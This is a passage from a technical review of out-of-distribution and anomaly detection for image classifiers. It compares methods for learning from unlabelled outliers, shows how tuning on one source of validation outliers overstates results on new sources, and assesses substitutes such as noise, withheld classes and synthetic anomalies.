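Katz-Samuels and colleagues built such mixtures from CIFAR-100 images and outlier datasets. With 10% outliers in the mixture and test outliers from the same dataset, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5%, against 18.9% for outlier exposure on the same mixtures. Outlier exposure treats the whole mixture as outliers, so it also trains the model to be less confident on the ID images in the mixture. In another experiment, the outliers in both the mixture and the test set were random web images. With 5% outliers in the mixture, WOODS had an FPR95 of 62.5% and outlier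 exposure 75.3%. When the methods trained on outliers alone instead of a mixture, the figures were 45.6% and 44.3%, so WOODS has no advantage once someone has separated the outliers.

Both methods depend heavily on training with the kind of outliers they will need to detect. WOODS accepted 0.5% of house numbers when its training mixture contained house numbers, but 71.7% when the mixture contained random web images.

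Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoD*, separate the mixture before training the detector. LoD works as follows.

1. Give every unlabelled input the same label, an extra class beyond the K real ones.
2. Train a classifier on all K + 1 classes, with three labelled ID images for every unlabelled one.
3. Record the loss of each unlabelled input in every epoch and average it.
4. Divide the inputs into two clusters by average loss, and treat the low-loss cluster as outliers.
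5. Train a detector on these outliers and the labelled ID images.

The method relies on conflicting labels. An unlabelled image of a cat gets the extra label, but the network also trains on many more cats labelled "cat", so the loss on that image stays high. No other labels conflict with the extra label on an outlier, so the network learns it easily.

On CIFAR-100 with 10% outliers, LoD had an average FPR95 of 1.6%. Geng and colleagues list WOODS at 7.8%, but that figure is for WOODS-alt, which uses a separate small network as its detector. With CIFAR-10 and textures, LoD reached 0.7% without outlier labels, compared with 3.60% achieved a year earlier with 2,000 labels. The comparison is loose because half of the earlier pool was noisy CIFAR-10 images. LoD did worse on harder outliers, with an FPR95 of 47.6% when Geng and colleagues took ID samples and outliers from different classes of TinyImageNet.

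### Learning from outliers gathered in use

WOODS and LoD need a large mixture before they can start. CSO, the method of Doorenbos and colleagues, starts with a detector that knows only ID samples and updates it after every batch of new images. At each step, the current detector labels all the images received so far, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data. CSO then combines two scores:

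score = (1 − α) × distance score + α × classifier score

The distance score is the difference from above, with the adjusted λ. The classifier is a network trained to separate ID samples from the images labelled as outliers. Its weight α is the number of those images divided by 300, capped at 1. With 100 such images, the classifier gets a third of the weight.

The labels can be quite wrong at first. In the chest X-ray test, about 10 of the 50 images in each batch showed disease. A detector with an FPR95 of 54%, like the Mahalanobis baseline there, would flag about five of the diseased images and two healthy ones. It would label the other diseased images as ID, and CSO would train on those wrong labels too.

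Even so, CSO improved on the baseline in all three medical collections. Averaged over time and collections, FPR95 was 44.8% for CSO and 57.4% for the Mahalanobis detector. On the retina photographs, which supplied only about 25 outliers in total, CSO's FPR95 was 61.9% and three rival methods did better.

### Where the settings came from

Training without outlier labels does not mean tuning without them. The table lists what each study used to choose its settings.

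| Method | Outliers for training | Outliers for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | a large pool | noise and altered ID images |
| DIAD | 5 to 120 labelled anomalies | labelled anomalies from the same dataset |
| WOODS | an unlabelled mixture | known outliers from the source used in the mixture |
| LoD | an unlabelled mixture | no validation set described |
| CSO | images labelled by the detector | labelled CIFAR-10 images |

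WOODS had by far the most validation data. When the mixture and the test used the same outlier dataset, Katz-Samuels and colleagues set aside about a fifth of that dataset for validation. When the mixture contained random web images, they had about 89,000 validation outliers. They used the validation outliers to choose between two values for one setting and among three for another. A hospital or factory that adopts WOODS because it has no labelled outliers cannot choose the settings this way.

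Geng and colleagues compared settings using the benchmark results themselves. With scenery as the outliers, FPR95 was 10.5% with one labelled ID image for every six unlabelled images and 3.3% with three labelled images for every unlabelled one. They kept the three-to-one ratio and 100 epochs to save computing time. Training for 500 epochs gave a lower FPR95 on textures (3.6% instead of 4.8%) but reduced accuracy by a point. LoD doesn't use a threshold to filter the mixture, but a user would still need labelled outliers to find out whether these settings suit other data.

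Doorenbos and colleagues chose the settings of CSO and all the methods they compared it with on one photograph task, with airplanes as the ID class and the other CIFAR-10 classes as outliers. CSO's settings hardly mattered on that task, where its AUROC stayed between 0.926 and 0.932 for all nine combinations of its two main settings. But the settings that worked best for AdaODD on photographs gave little weight to the unlabelled X-rays, so it was the only one of the best methods that did not improve as more X-rays were added.

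Katz-Samuels and colleagues also propose choosing settings on unlabelled data, though they support this only with a proof and did not use it in their experiments. The user holds back part of the mixture, sets each candidate's threshold on known ID samples, and keeps the candidate that accepts the fewest inputs from the held-back part. The earlier comparison of 885 against 915 accepted inputs works the same way.

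But false alarms vary by chance. With 900 ID inputs, the difference between two detectors' false alarms has a standard error of about nine inputs if their mistakes are independent, which is small compared with a gap of 30 outliers. With 990 ID inputs and only 10 outliers, the standard error is nearly ten inputs, about as large as the total number of outliers. The possible error in the proof is also inversely proportional to the share of outliers. Unlabelled validation therefore needs either fairly common outliers or a very large sample, whereas with labels the user can leave the ID inputs' false alarms out of the comparison.

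## Overfitting to the kind of outlier in the validation set

A detector can overfit its validation outliers by memorising individual images, in which case it does worse on new images from the same source. It can also overfit by learning to recognise the source, in which case it does well on new images from that source but badly on outliers from other sources.

Testing on held-out images from the same source reveals only whether the detector has memorised the validation outliers, as the earlier example of a house-number detector showed. Collecting more outliers from that source reduces memorisation and makes the validation score less optimistic, but it does not help the detector with other kinds of outlier.

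### Tests on unseen sources

Finding out whether a detector has learned to detect outliers from only one source requires testing it on a source not used in tuning. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, did this with three datasets at a time: one for ID images, one for tuning outliers and one for test outliers. They ran each method on 308 such combinations of digits, letters, clothing, photographs and noise. Half of the test images were outliers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

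The clearest failure was a network trained directly to separate the ID images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but it averaged only 68% accuracy when the outliers came from a third. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more a test on the same outlier dataset overstated its accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger photographs, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

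These accuracies depend on each method's threshold, which was set using the tuning outliers. Some of the simpler methods may have lost accuracy only because their thresholds were too high or too low for the new outliers. Setting the threshold from ID samples avoids this particular problem.

Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the widest variety of outliers available and choosing a method that is unlikely to overfit them. The extreme case of such a method is a detector with nothing to tune, like the one presented in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). It beat existing methods on Shafaei and colleagues' test and did at least about as well as them on the conventional test, where their settings could be tuned using explicit outliers.

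Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, applied the same idea to chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue slides. They grouped the outliers into unrelated images, badly prepared images (such as an X-ray taken from the wrong side) and images of diseases missing from the training data. For frontal chest X-rays, they used 14 kinds of unrelated image, from handwritten digits to X-rays of hands. They tuned on three randomly chosen kinds and tested on the other 11.

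Cao and colleagues' best method on average was a binary classifier that used the features of an existing network to separate ID images from tuning outliers. This is nearly the opposite of what Shafaei and colleagues found. Cao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different data and tasks, but they also suspect that tuning on three kinds of outlier rather than one helped the classifier. They repeated part of the experiment with fewer tuning datasets and found that the gap between the four best methods closed quickly as they added datasets, so the choice of method mattered less when the tuning outliers were more varied. Another possible reason for the disagreement is that their classifier only fitted weights to existing features, while the one that failed in the earlier study was an entire network.

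In the hardest task, Cao and colleagues tuned on X-rays of one unfamiliar disease and tested on three others. No method was significantly better than guessing across all the repeated trials. Outliers this similar to the training data are hard to detect even when the validation and test outliers come from the same source, so the result does not show how much of the failure came from tuning on a different disease.

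The source of the tuning outliers can also change which detector looks best. Mondal and colleagues tuned several post-hoc detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD and compared their FPR95 on each test set, using two networks. The same detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of the detectors could change. They conclude that detectors with more settings are especially sensitive to the tuning dataset. They do not report how often the ranking changed, so the result does not show that the tuning dataset usually matters.

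### Same-source and new-source results

Lee and Kang measured how much of a tuned detector's apparent gain remains when the outliers come from a different source. They used 11 public ImageNet networks and trained six network designs three times each for CIFAR-100. They used five outlier datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, and compared two protocols for each dataset.

1. Split the ID images into two halves, and split every outlier dataset into two halves as well.
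2. For the same-source result, fit the score on the first half of the ID images and the first half of the test source.
3. For the new-source result, fit it on the same ID images and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets.
4. In both cases, measure AUROC on the second half of the ID images and the second half of the test source.

The new-source fit uses several datasets instead of one, and usually more outliers, so a shortage of data does not explain why it does worse.

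They needed an untuned score for comparison. It uses the class distances, which are the squared distances from an image's features to the mean of each class, measured as in the Mahalanobis detector:

score = log(smallest class distance) − log(variance of the class distances)

An ID image usually lies close to one class and far from most others. Its smallest distance is therefore low and the variance of its distances is high, which gives it a low score.

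The fitted scores range from a formula with one fitted constant to a neural network. The simplest score is the smallest distance minus α times the variance, where α is the fitted constant. A larger version fits weights to 13 summary numbers, such as the smallest distance, the energy and the lead of the top logit. The largest versions use all of the network's features. The table gives AUROC on the same source, then on a new one.

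| What is fitted | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 → 0.891 | 0.808 → 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on OpenOOD's validation source | 0.894 → 0.894 | 0.807 → 0.807 |
| One constant, chosen on the test source | 0.899 → 0.894 | 0.823 → 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 0.921 → 0.902 | 0.852 → 0.804 |
| Neural network on the same 13 numbers | 0.934 → 0.898 | 0.876 → 0.798 |
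| Weights for all features | 0.989 → 0.917 | 0.945 → 0.747 |
| Neural network on all features | 0.991 → 0.914 | 0.942 → 0.745 |

With the constant chosen on OpenOOD's validation source, the score was only marginally better than the untuned score. Both beat the smallest distance alone, which had an AUROC of about 0.87 on ImageNet and 0.79 on CIFAR-100. The untuned score did this without using any outliers.

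Fitting weights to all features produced the most misleading results. On ImageNet, it added 9.8 points to the untuned score when the test outliers came from the same source as the validation outliers, but only 2.5 points when they came from a new source. On CIFAR-100, it added 13.7 points on the same source but made detection 6.1 points worse on a new one. Someone who tested only on the same source would have chosen the fitted weights in both cases.

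The difference is even larger at the threshold a user would set. On ImageNet, the FPR95 of this fit rose from 5.0% on outliers from the same source to 35.3% on outliers from a new one, compared with 41.7% for the untuned score. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for the untuned score.

The losses differed across sources. For the weights on all ImageNet features, AUROC fell by 15.1 points on SSB-hard, a set of near outliers, but by only 2.8 points on OpenImage-O, a set of varied web photographs.

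The number of fitted parameters explains little of this. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers but increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the same-source AUROC on ImageNet rose by 1.3 points and the new-source AUROC fell by 0.3. Changing the information available to the fit had a much larger effect.

### Sorted and unsorted class distances

To find out which information caused the problem, Lee and Kang fitted weights to the full list of class distances, once in its original order and once sorted from smallest to largest. Both versions also include the overall length of the image's rescaled features, and both have the same number of weights. Sorting removes only the information about which distance belongs to which class.

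Here is an invented example with three classes.

| Image | Dog | Truck | Daisy | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID photograph of a dog | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1, 9, 10 |
| Plant outlier | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5, 9, 10 |
| Building outlier | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5, 9, 10 |

A detector fitted on plants can learn from the unsorted distances that outliers lie fairly close to daisies. This helps it detect other plants but not buildings, which lie closer to trucks. After sorting, the plant and the building have the same distances, so the detector can only learn that a smallest distance of 5 is unusually large, which is true of both.

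The actual results follow the same pattern, again with the same-source AUROC first.

| Class distances | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 0.921 → 0.889 | 0.869 → 0.800 |
| Unsorted | 0.984 → 0.901 | 0.930 → 0.761 |

The unsorted version lost more on all 11 ImageNet networks and all six CIFAR-100 designs, so knowing which classes an outlier resembles accounts for much of the false gain. The information is not always harmful, since the unsorted version was still slightly better on new ImageNet sources. But that advantage reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the strength of the penalty on large weights instead of tuning it.

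With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the unsorted version was 4.6 points better than the sorted version on outliers from the same source as the validation set, but 13.5 points worse on outliers from a new source. A user who chose between them by validation score could therefore pick the version that does worse on the new source.

### Why the gap depends on a length and an angle

For linear scores, Lee and Kang derive the gap between the two protocols. Rescale the features so that they have a standard deviation of one in every direction, for ID images and outliers alike, and put the centre of the ID images at zero. The centre of outlier source t then lies at a displacement Δ_t. A linear score with weights w separates the two groups by

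separation = (w · Δ_t) / |w|

This is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. It is largest when w points in the same direction as the displacement Δ_t, as w will when fitted on source t. The separation is then |Δ_t|.

A fit on other sources points along their average displacement, Δ̄. If θ is the angle between Δ̄ and Δ_t, the separation on source t is

(Δ̄ · Δ_t) / |Δ̄| = |Δ_t| cos θ

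Subtracting this from the same-source result gives

gap = |Δ_t| (1 − cos θ)

The gap is zero if all sources lie in the same direction from the ID data. It grows with the angle between them and with the length of the displacement.

Suppose there are two features. The horizontal one measures how far an image is from every class, and the vertical one is positive for images that resemble flowers and negative for those that resemble vehicles. Plants are centred at (2, 1.5) and buildings at (2, −1.5). Each displacement has a length of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is

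cos θ = (2 × 2 − 1.5 × 1.5) / (2.5 × 2.5) = 0.28

The gap is 2.5 × (1 − 0.28) = 1.8. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table shows how well three fits detect plants.

| Fit | Direction of w | Separation | AUROC on plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| On plants | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| On buildings | (2, −1.5) | 0.7 | 0.69 |
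| Using only the horizontal feature | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.92 |

The horizontal feature scores four points lower on plants than the fit on plants does, but it works equally well on buildings. Sorting the class distances has a similar effect because it hides the differences between sources.

Lee and Kang compared the formula with the measured gap for 274 combinations of ImageNet network and input, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide which classes an image resembles and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The angle can affect the gap more than the length of the displacement does. With the 13 summary numbers, the average displacement was 1.61 and the cosine was 0.891, so the formula gives a gap of about 0.18, and the measured gap was 0.17. With 13 random combinations of the features, the displacement was only 0.55, but the cosine was 0.403, so the formula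 gives a larger gap of about 0.33, and the measured gap was 0.41.

The formula can be applied without refitting the score, but it requires outliers from at least two sources, because a user cannot calculate the angle from only one.

### Limits of the evidence

These experiments cover two benchmarks, and fitting weights to all features was worthwhile on a new source in only one of them. The fitted scores were all linear except for one type of neural network. The formula is exact only when the score is linear and ID images and outliers vary in the same way around their centres. With a finite sample, the measured gap ranged from about three quarters to five thirds of the predicted gap.

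Each source also supplied a large set of outliers for fitting, between about 2,800 and 24,500. Even the single constant that lost nothing was chosen using about 8,800 outliers on ImageNet and 5,000 on CIFAR-100. With 20 outliers, the choice of constant would be much noisier. Weights for 1,000 features would also overfit to the individual outliers, which would add to the loss from overfitting to their source.

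A new source of outliers in deployment may also differ more from the validation sources than these datasets differ from one another. Most of the datasets are collections of ordinary photographs, and none contains the output of a broken sensor. The new-source result is closer than the same-source result to what a user can expect, but it can still be too high.

### A few outliers from several sources

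Adding sources can improve the fit. Lee and Kang repeated the class-distance experiment, varying the number of sources used for fitting. The table gives AUROC on a new source, averaged over all possible choices of sources.

| Sources used for fitting | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.764 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
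| 3 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.797 | 0.746 |
| 5 | | | 0.800 | 0.761 |

Using all available sources instead of one added five to nine points for the unsorted distances and one to four points for the sorted ones. Some of the gain may have come from having more outliers rather than more varied ones. But each source already supplied thousands, so adding more of the same kind would probably have helped less.

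In the two-feature example, suppose the user adds textures, centred at (2, 0), to the buildings. The average displacement becomes (2, −0.75), which is closer to the direction of the plants, and AUROC on plants rises from 0.69 to 0.83. This happens because averaging keeps what the sources have in common and partly cancels what is specific to each.

Variety also makes the measured performance of a fixed detector more reliable. If its AUROC varies between sources with a standard deviation of τ, and a user collects n outliers split equally among S sources, then the estimate of its average AUROC has

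standard error = √(τ²/S + (sampling error with n outliers)²)

On the network where Lee and Kang's untuned score did best, its AUROC ranged from 0.87 on SSB-hard to nearly 1.00 on iNaturalist plants. The standard deviation across the five sources was about five points. The table uses this standard deviation for τ, along with the earlier sampling errors for an AUROC of 0.90.

| Outliers | Sources | Standard error |
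|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 5 | 5.1 points |

Twenty outliers from five sources are therefore about as informative as 1,000 from one. This holds only if the five sources resemble a random sample of the sources that outliers will come from in use. For example, five plant datasets would not count as five sources if the detector is also expected to receive scanned documents.

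Some evidence suggests that one type of outlier can be enough. Shvetsova and colleagues came within 2% of the best settings with 20 anomalies of a single type, and the single constant in the table above did as well when chosen on one source as on several. These results are compatible with the larger losses elsewhere, because a constant that balances two general measures of distance can encode far less about plants than 1,000 separate weights can. The size of an autoencoder's bottleneck is probably more like the constant. Using one source is therefore less risky for choosing among a few general settings than for fitting weights, though even a few settings can suit one source better than another.

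### Leaving out one source at a time

A user who has outliers from several sources can measure the effect directly, by cross-validation with one whole source in each fold.

1. Group the outliers by where they came from, such as the dataset, hospital or machine. Keep closely related sources together.
2. Set one source aside. For each candidate, compute AUROC on each remaining source separately and average the results. Choose the candidate with the highest average.
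3. Measure the chosen candidate on the source set aside, using ID samples that played no part in the choice.
4. Repeat until each source has been left out once, then average the results with equal weight.
5. Measure an untuned score on the same sources and compare.
6. If tuning comes out ahead, choose the final candidate using all the sources.

Taking tuning and test outliers from different datasets is stricter than DCV-ROOD's rule, which keeps each outlier class in one fold but still lets the same dataset supply both. Averaging results by source also keeps the largest source from dominating. SSB-hard, for example, contains 56% of the outliers in Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments, so it would largely determine a pooled AUROC.

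In the invented example below, the user has four sources and two candidate settings, A and B. The last two columns show which setting performs better on the other three sources and how well that setting performs on the one left out.

| Source left out | Untuned | A | B | Chosen on the other three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 | B | 0.90 |
| Buildings | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 | A | 0.78 |
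| Scans | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | B | 0.90 |
| Textures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | B | 0.86 |
| **Average** | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.875 | | 0.860 |

With only plants in the validation set, the user would have picked A, which does worst on buildings. With all four sources, B has the highest average and appears to beat the untuned score by one point. But when the validation set lacks buildings, tuning picks A and does badly on them. Averaged over the four sources, using tuning to choose between A and B scores half a point below the untuned score.

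The difference between tuning and not tuning ranges from −8 to +3 points across the four sources, so its average has a standard error of about 2.6 points. These results give no good reason to prefer tuning, though they don't show that it is harmful. Labelling more images from the same sources would hardly reduce the standard error. The user could keep the untuned score for now and look for a fifth source.

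### What learnability theory guarantees

There is no general theoretical guarantee that a detector tuned on one source of outliers will work on another. Unless the detector rejects everything outside the ID region, it accepts some part of the outside space, where outliers could fall. If all the outliers from a new source fell there, the detector's FPR95 on that source would be 100%, however well it did in validation.

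Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that receives only ID samples. It is given the set of possible pairs of ID and outlier distributions, but not which pair it faces. They call detection learnable if, for every possible pair, enough ID samples bring the error as close as desired to the lowest achievable, with high probability. The sample size needed can depend on the pair in the non-uniform version of this definition, while the stronger, uniform version requires one size that is enough for all pairs.

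Detection can be provably impossible to learn, even in the weaker sense, when ID samples and outliers never overlap. Infinitely many ID regions fit any finite set of ID samples, so a point between two samples could be ID or an outlier. Further assumptions make detection learnable.

| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| ID samples and outliers do not overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a distance τ apart | yes | yes, if the ID region's size has a known limit |
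| They do not overlap, and the ID or outlier density is smooth to a known degree | yes | yes, if the ID region's size has a known limit |
| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex, in two or more dimensions | no | no |
| As in the row above, and the ID distribution has a density | yes | no |

Here τ is a minimum separation, not the spread between sources. The corresponding detector accepts a point only if no possible outlier source could have produced it, given the ID samples. When the separation is at least τ, the detector accepts the points within τ of an ID sample, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. With enough samples, it accepts nearly all ID inputs and no outliers.

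But the theory assumes that the user knows τ. A validation set of plants shows how close plants come to the ID data, and outliers from another source may come closer. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as separation. The user still has to assume or test whether a particular application has these properties.

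## Tuning without real outliers

A user who has no labelled outliers can tune on substitutes, choose settings by a rule that needs no outliers, or use a detector that has no settings. Substitutes are easy to make in large numbers, which nearly eliminates the sampling error that comes with a set of 20 real outliers. But they may differ from the outliers that arrive in use, and making more substitutes does not reduce that difference.

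### Noise and adversarial images

Mondal and colleagues compared three kinds of substitute for real outliers. The easiest to make is a noise image. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation σ of 32, 64 or 128, then clipped it to between 0 and 255. ReAct had already used noise images to tune its detector for ImageNet.

An adversarial image is an ID image with a small change that makes the classifier more likely to get it wrong:

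x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the classifier's loss on image x with true label y. ODIN changes pixels similarly, but to raise the probability of the top class. Mondal and colleagues tried ε values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. If an outlier must belong to a new class, an altered photograph of a dog is still an ID sample, so these images are outliers only in the sense that the network was not trained on anything quite like them.

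Each substitute has its own setting, σ or ε. Mondal and colleagues tuned the detector at each level of that setting, generated fresh substitutes, and kept the level with the best result. This compares AUROCs from tests of different difficulty, so it may favour the level whose substitutes are easiest to detect over the one that gives the best detector settings for real outliers.

### Withholding classes from training

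Mondal and colleagues' own method uses some of the training classes as outliers. It works as follows.

1. Choose M of the n training classes at random and treat their images as outliers.
2. Train a new network of the original design on the other n − M classes.
3. Draw S validation sets, each with equal numbers of ID images and withheld ones.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for N random choices of classes.
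5. Find the detector settings φ with the lowest average loss over all the networks and validation sets.
6. Do all this for several values of M, measure each winner again on freshly drawn validation sets, and keep the M with the best result.
7. Use the settings found for that M on the original network, which knows all n classes.

The average loss in step 5 is

ℓ(φ | M) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j L(φ; network i, validation set j)

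In the experiments, L is the negative AUROC, so lower is better. The printed algorithm has "arg max" where it should minimise this loss. "Arg max" would be correct only if ℓ stood for the AUROC itself.

Like leftover images, withheld images match the ID samples in resolution and framing, and they are usually near outliers. They cover few kinds of outlier if M is too small, and the new networks differ too much from the original if M is too large.

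The printed algorithm draws its ID validation images from the data that the new network trained on, which could distort the tuning. Networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, so the chosen settings may partly separate training images from unseen ones. Holding some ID images out of training for validation would avoid this.

### Which substitute suited which detector

Mondal and colleagues tested five post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class version of ImageNet, using two networks for the full ImageNet. That gives 27 combinations of network and test set for each detector. The table shows the average AUROC over all 27 and how often withheld classes gave the best result.

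| Detector | Settings | Noise | Adversarial | Withheld classes | Withheld classes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 13 of 27 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.826 | 0.838 | 0.834 | 4 of 27 |
| KNN | 1 | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 15 of 27 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.780 | 0.839 | 0.851 | 17 of 27 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.849 | 22 of 27 |

Withheld classes helped VRA and PLF most. No substitute was consistently best for the detectors with one setting. Adversarial images were usually better for ASH. When withheld classes were better for KNN, the difference was often tiny. On CIFAR-10, for example, they were better on all six test sets, but by less than 0.1 points.

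Noise had the lowest average for every detector, though it was the best choice for ReAct on four of the five test sets with ResNet-50. Its averages are probably low because noise looks so unlike a photograph that many choices of settings detect it almost perfectly, including some that do badly on real outliers. Having more settings to tune gives more opportunities for this, and VRA tuned on noise averaged only 0.745 on CIFAR-10, against 0.898 with withheld classes. Tuning a single setting on noise can also go wrong, as with KNN, which averaged 0.714 on ImageNet with ResNet-50 when tuned on noise and 0.826 with either of the other substitutes.

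### Withheld classes against real outliers

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on OpenOOD's validation outliers. The table shows the average change in each detector's AUROC, in points, across the four benchmarks when withheld classes replaced the real outliers.

| Detector | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| ASH | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| KNN | 0.0 | −0.5 |
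| VRA | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| PLF | −0.3 | −2.2 |

VRA and PLF lost the most when tuned on withheld classes instead of real outliers, even though withheld classes had helped them the most compared with the other substitutes. On CIFAR-10's far outliers, PLF's score fell from 0.927 with real outliers to 0.906 with withheld classes, while ASH's rose from 0.785 to 0.807.

On the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on withheld classes did better than tuning on real outliers in eight of ten comparisons on near outliers, but worse in all ten on far outliers, by an average of 1.7 points. This is consistent with the tuning data, since withheld classes are mostly near outliers and OpenOOD's validation outliers for ImageNet are far ones. Those validation outliers also come from the same source as one of the far test sets, which may exaggerate their advantage.

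### Retraining costs and unstable choices

The method requires training many extra networks. Mondal and colleagues tried five values of M on CIFAR-10 with ten random splits each, which took 50 networks. CIFAR-100 took 80, and each network design for the full ImageNet took 30. They say each experiment takes about half an hour on a workstation, and warn that transformers, language models and tasks such as image segmentation would need more computation. Lee and Kang trained a small CIFAR-100 network in 8 minutes on one graphics card and a large one in 57. At those speeds, training 80 networks would take about 11 hours for the small network or 76 for the large one. The user only has to train these networks once per network design and training recipe, and can then tune any number of post-hoc detectors on them.

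The number of withheld classes usually made little difference, but the rule for setting it did not always give the best value. On the 200-class benchmark, ASH, KNN and PLF would have scored about 0.9 points higher with 30 classes withheld than with the number the rule gave.

Lee and Kang tested the method on CIFAR-100 by tuning only the constant α in their simplest fitted score (the smallest class distance minus α times the variance). The chosen α varied tenfold depending on which classes were withheld, and the resulting detector did worse than their untuned score. A tenfold change in a setting does not always change AUROC much, but a user who trains only one or two extra networks to save time could get almost any α in that range. Averaging over many splits should make the choice more stable, but it cannot correct an error that all the retrained networks share.

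### Synthetic anomalies from ten normal images

Generating anomalies from normal images avoids the retraining. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, did this in two ways. CutPaste copies a random patch of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The other way uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. It takes two normal images and mixes their internal representations h₁ and h₂:

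h = 0.3 h₁ + 0.7 h₂

The result has a realistic texture and background, but the object may be deformed. Fung and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet, without adapting it to the new images. They split the normal images into two equal groups and combined every image in one group with every image in the other, so 10 images gave 5 × 5 = 25 anomalies and 20 gave 100.

They used these anomalies to choose which of ten pre-trained networks would supply the features for a nearest-neighbour detector. In some tasks, one species of bird or flower was normal and all the others were anomalies. In the rest, intact examples of a factory product were normal and defective ones were anomalies. The table shows how often each method picked the network that was best on real anomalies. Picking at random would succeed one time in ten.

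| Chosen using | Birds | Flowers | Factory products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone (the largest network) | 32 of 200 | 49 of 102 | 5 of 27 |
| Unrelated TinyImageNet photographs | 59 of 200 | 57 of 102 | 5 of 27 |
| CutPaste anomalies | 62 of 200 | 37 of 102 | 3 of 27 |
| Diffusion anomalies | 109 of 200 | 62 of 102 | 2 of 27 |

The TinyImageNet photographs are real images from outside the normal class, and they were as numerous as the synthetic anomalies. They worked less well than the diffusion anomalies on birds and flowers because nearly every network separated them from normal images almost perfectly, which gave little basis for choosing a network. Real outliers that are too easy to detect can therefore be less useful for tuning than synthetic ones of the right difficulty.

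Choosing a better network did not always improve detection much. On birds, the networks chosen with diffusion anomalies had an average AUROC of 0.988, against 0.982 for always using the largest. The benefit was greater when Fung and colleagues looked only at the hardest other species for each bird. The largest network then averaged 0.653, the networks chosen with diffusion anomalies 0.737, and the networks that were actually best 0.826.

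Neither kind of synthetic anomaly was reliable for factory products, whose defects are small and local, such as a bent pin on a chip. On one of the two product collections, using the largest network gave an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.706 for diffusion anomalies and 0.717 for CutPaste.

Five synthetic anomalies per task were enough to rank the ten networks well for birds (rank correlation 0.82) and flowers (0.91). But these rankings average the results over all species, so the bird ranking used about 1,000 anomalies in total. They do not show that five anomalies are enough for a single task.

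Someone who knows what faults to expect can imitate them more closely. In *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*, Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) started with sound from the cabins of healthy electric cars. They altered its spectrograms (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time) to resemble faults such as whining and wind noise. Models chosen with these engineered anomalies did better on five kinds of fault than models chosen by conventional rules. The test faults were also synthetic, although a jury of acoustics experts had judged their realism. Kunte and colleagues note that synthetic anomalies can mislead if real faults differ much from them.

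### Choosing by agreement between models

If a user has unlabelled data that contains some anomalies, the candidate detectors' scores on that data can help the user choose between them. Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, assumes that a well-chosen group of detectors is usually right when its members agree. The method starts with about 25 detectors and considers groups of five. It keeps groups whose members broadly agree on which samples are the strongest anomalies. Among these, it prefers groups whose members rank ordinary samples differently, which suggests that the detectors work differently and are less likely to make the same mistakes.

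Averaging the members' rankings turns the group itself into a detector. On nine tabular datasets, the area under its precision-recall curve averaged 0.47, against 0.29 for the average single detector. The average single detector is a fair baseline for someone who would otherwise pick one at random, but this result does not show that the group matches the best single detector.

The group can also evaluate other detectors by measuring how far their rankings of the samples are from its own. Differences count for more on samples that rank high and on samples where the group's members agree. The resulting order of the detectors had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the order based on true labels.

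These results are impressive for a method that needs no labels from the user, but labels influenced its design. Idan changed the definition of an ordinary sample after poor early results, and chose several weights and cut-offs because they worked best in the experiments. Kunte and colleagues point out the more basic weakness that poor models can also produce similar outputs. If most of the candidates miss the same kind of fault, a detector that catches it will produce different outputs from the rest.

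### A label-free criterion for machine sounds

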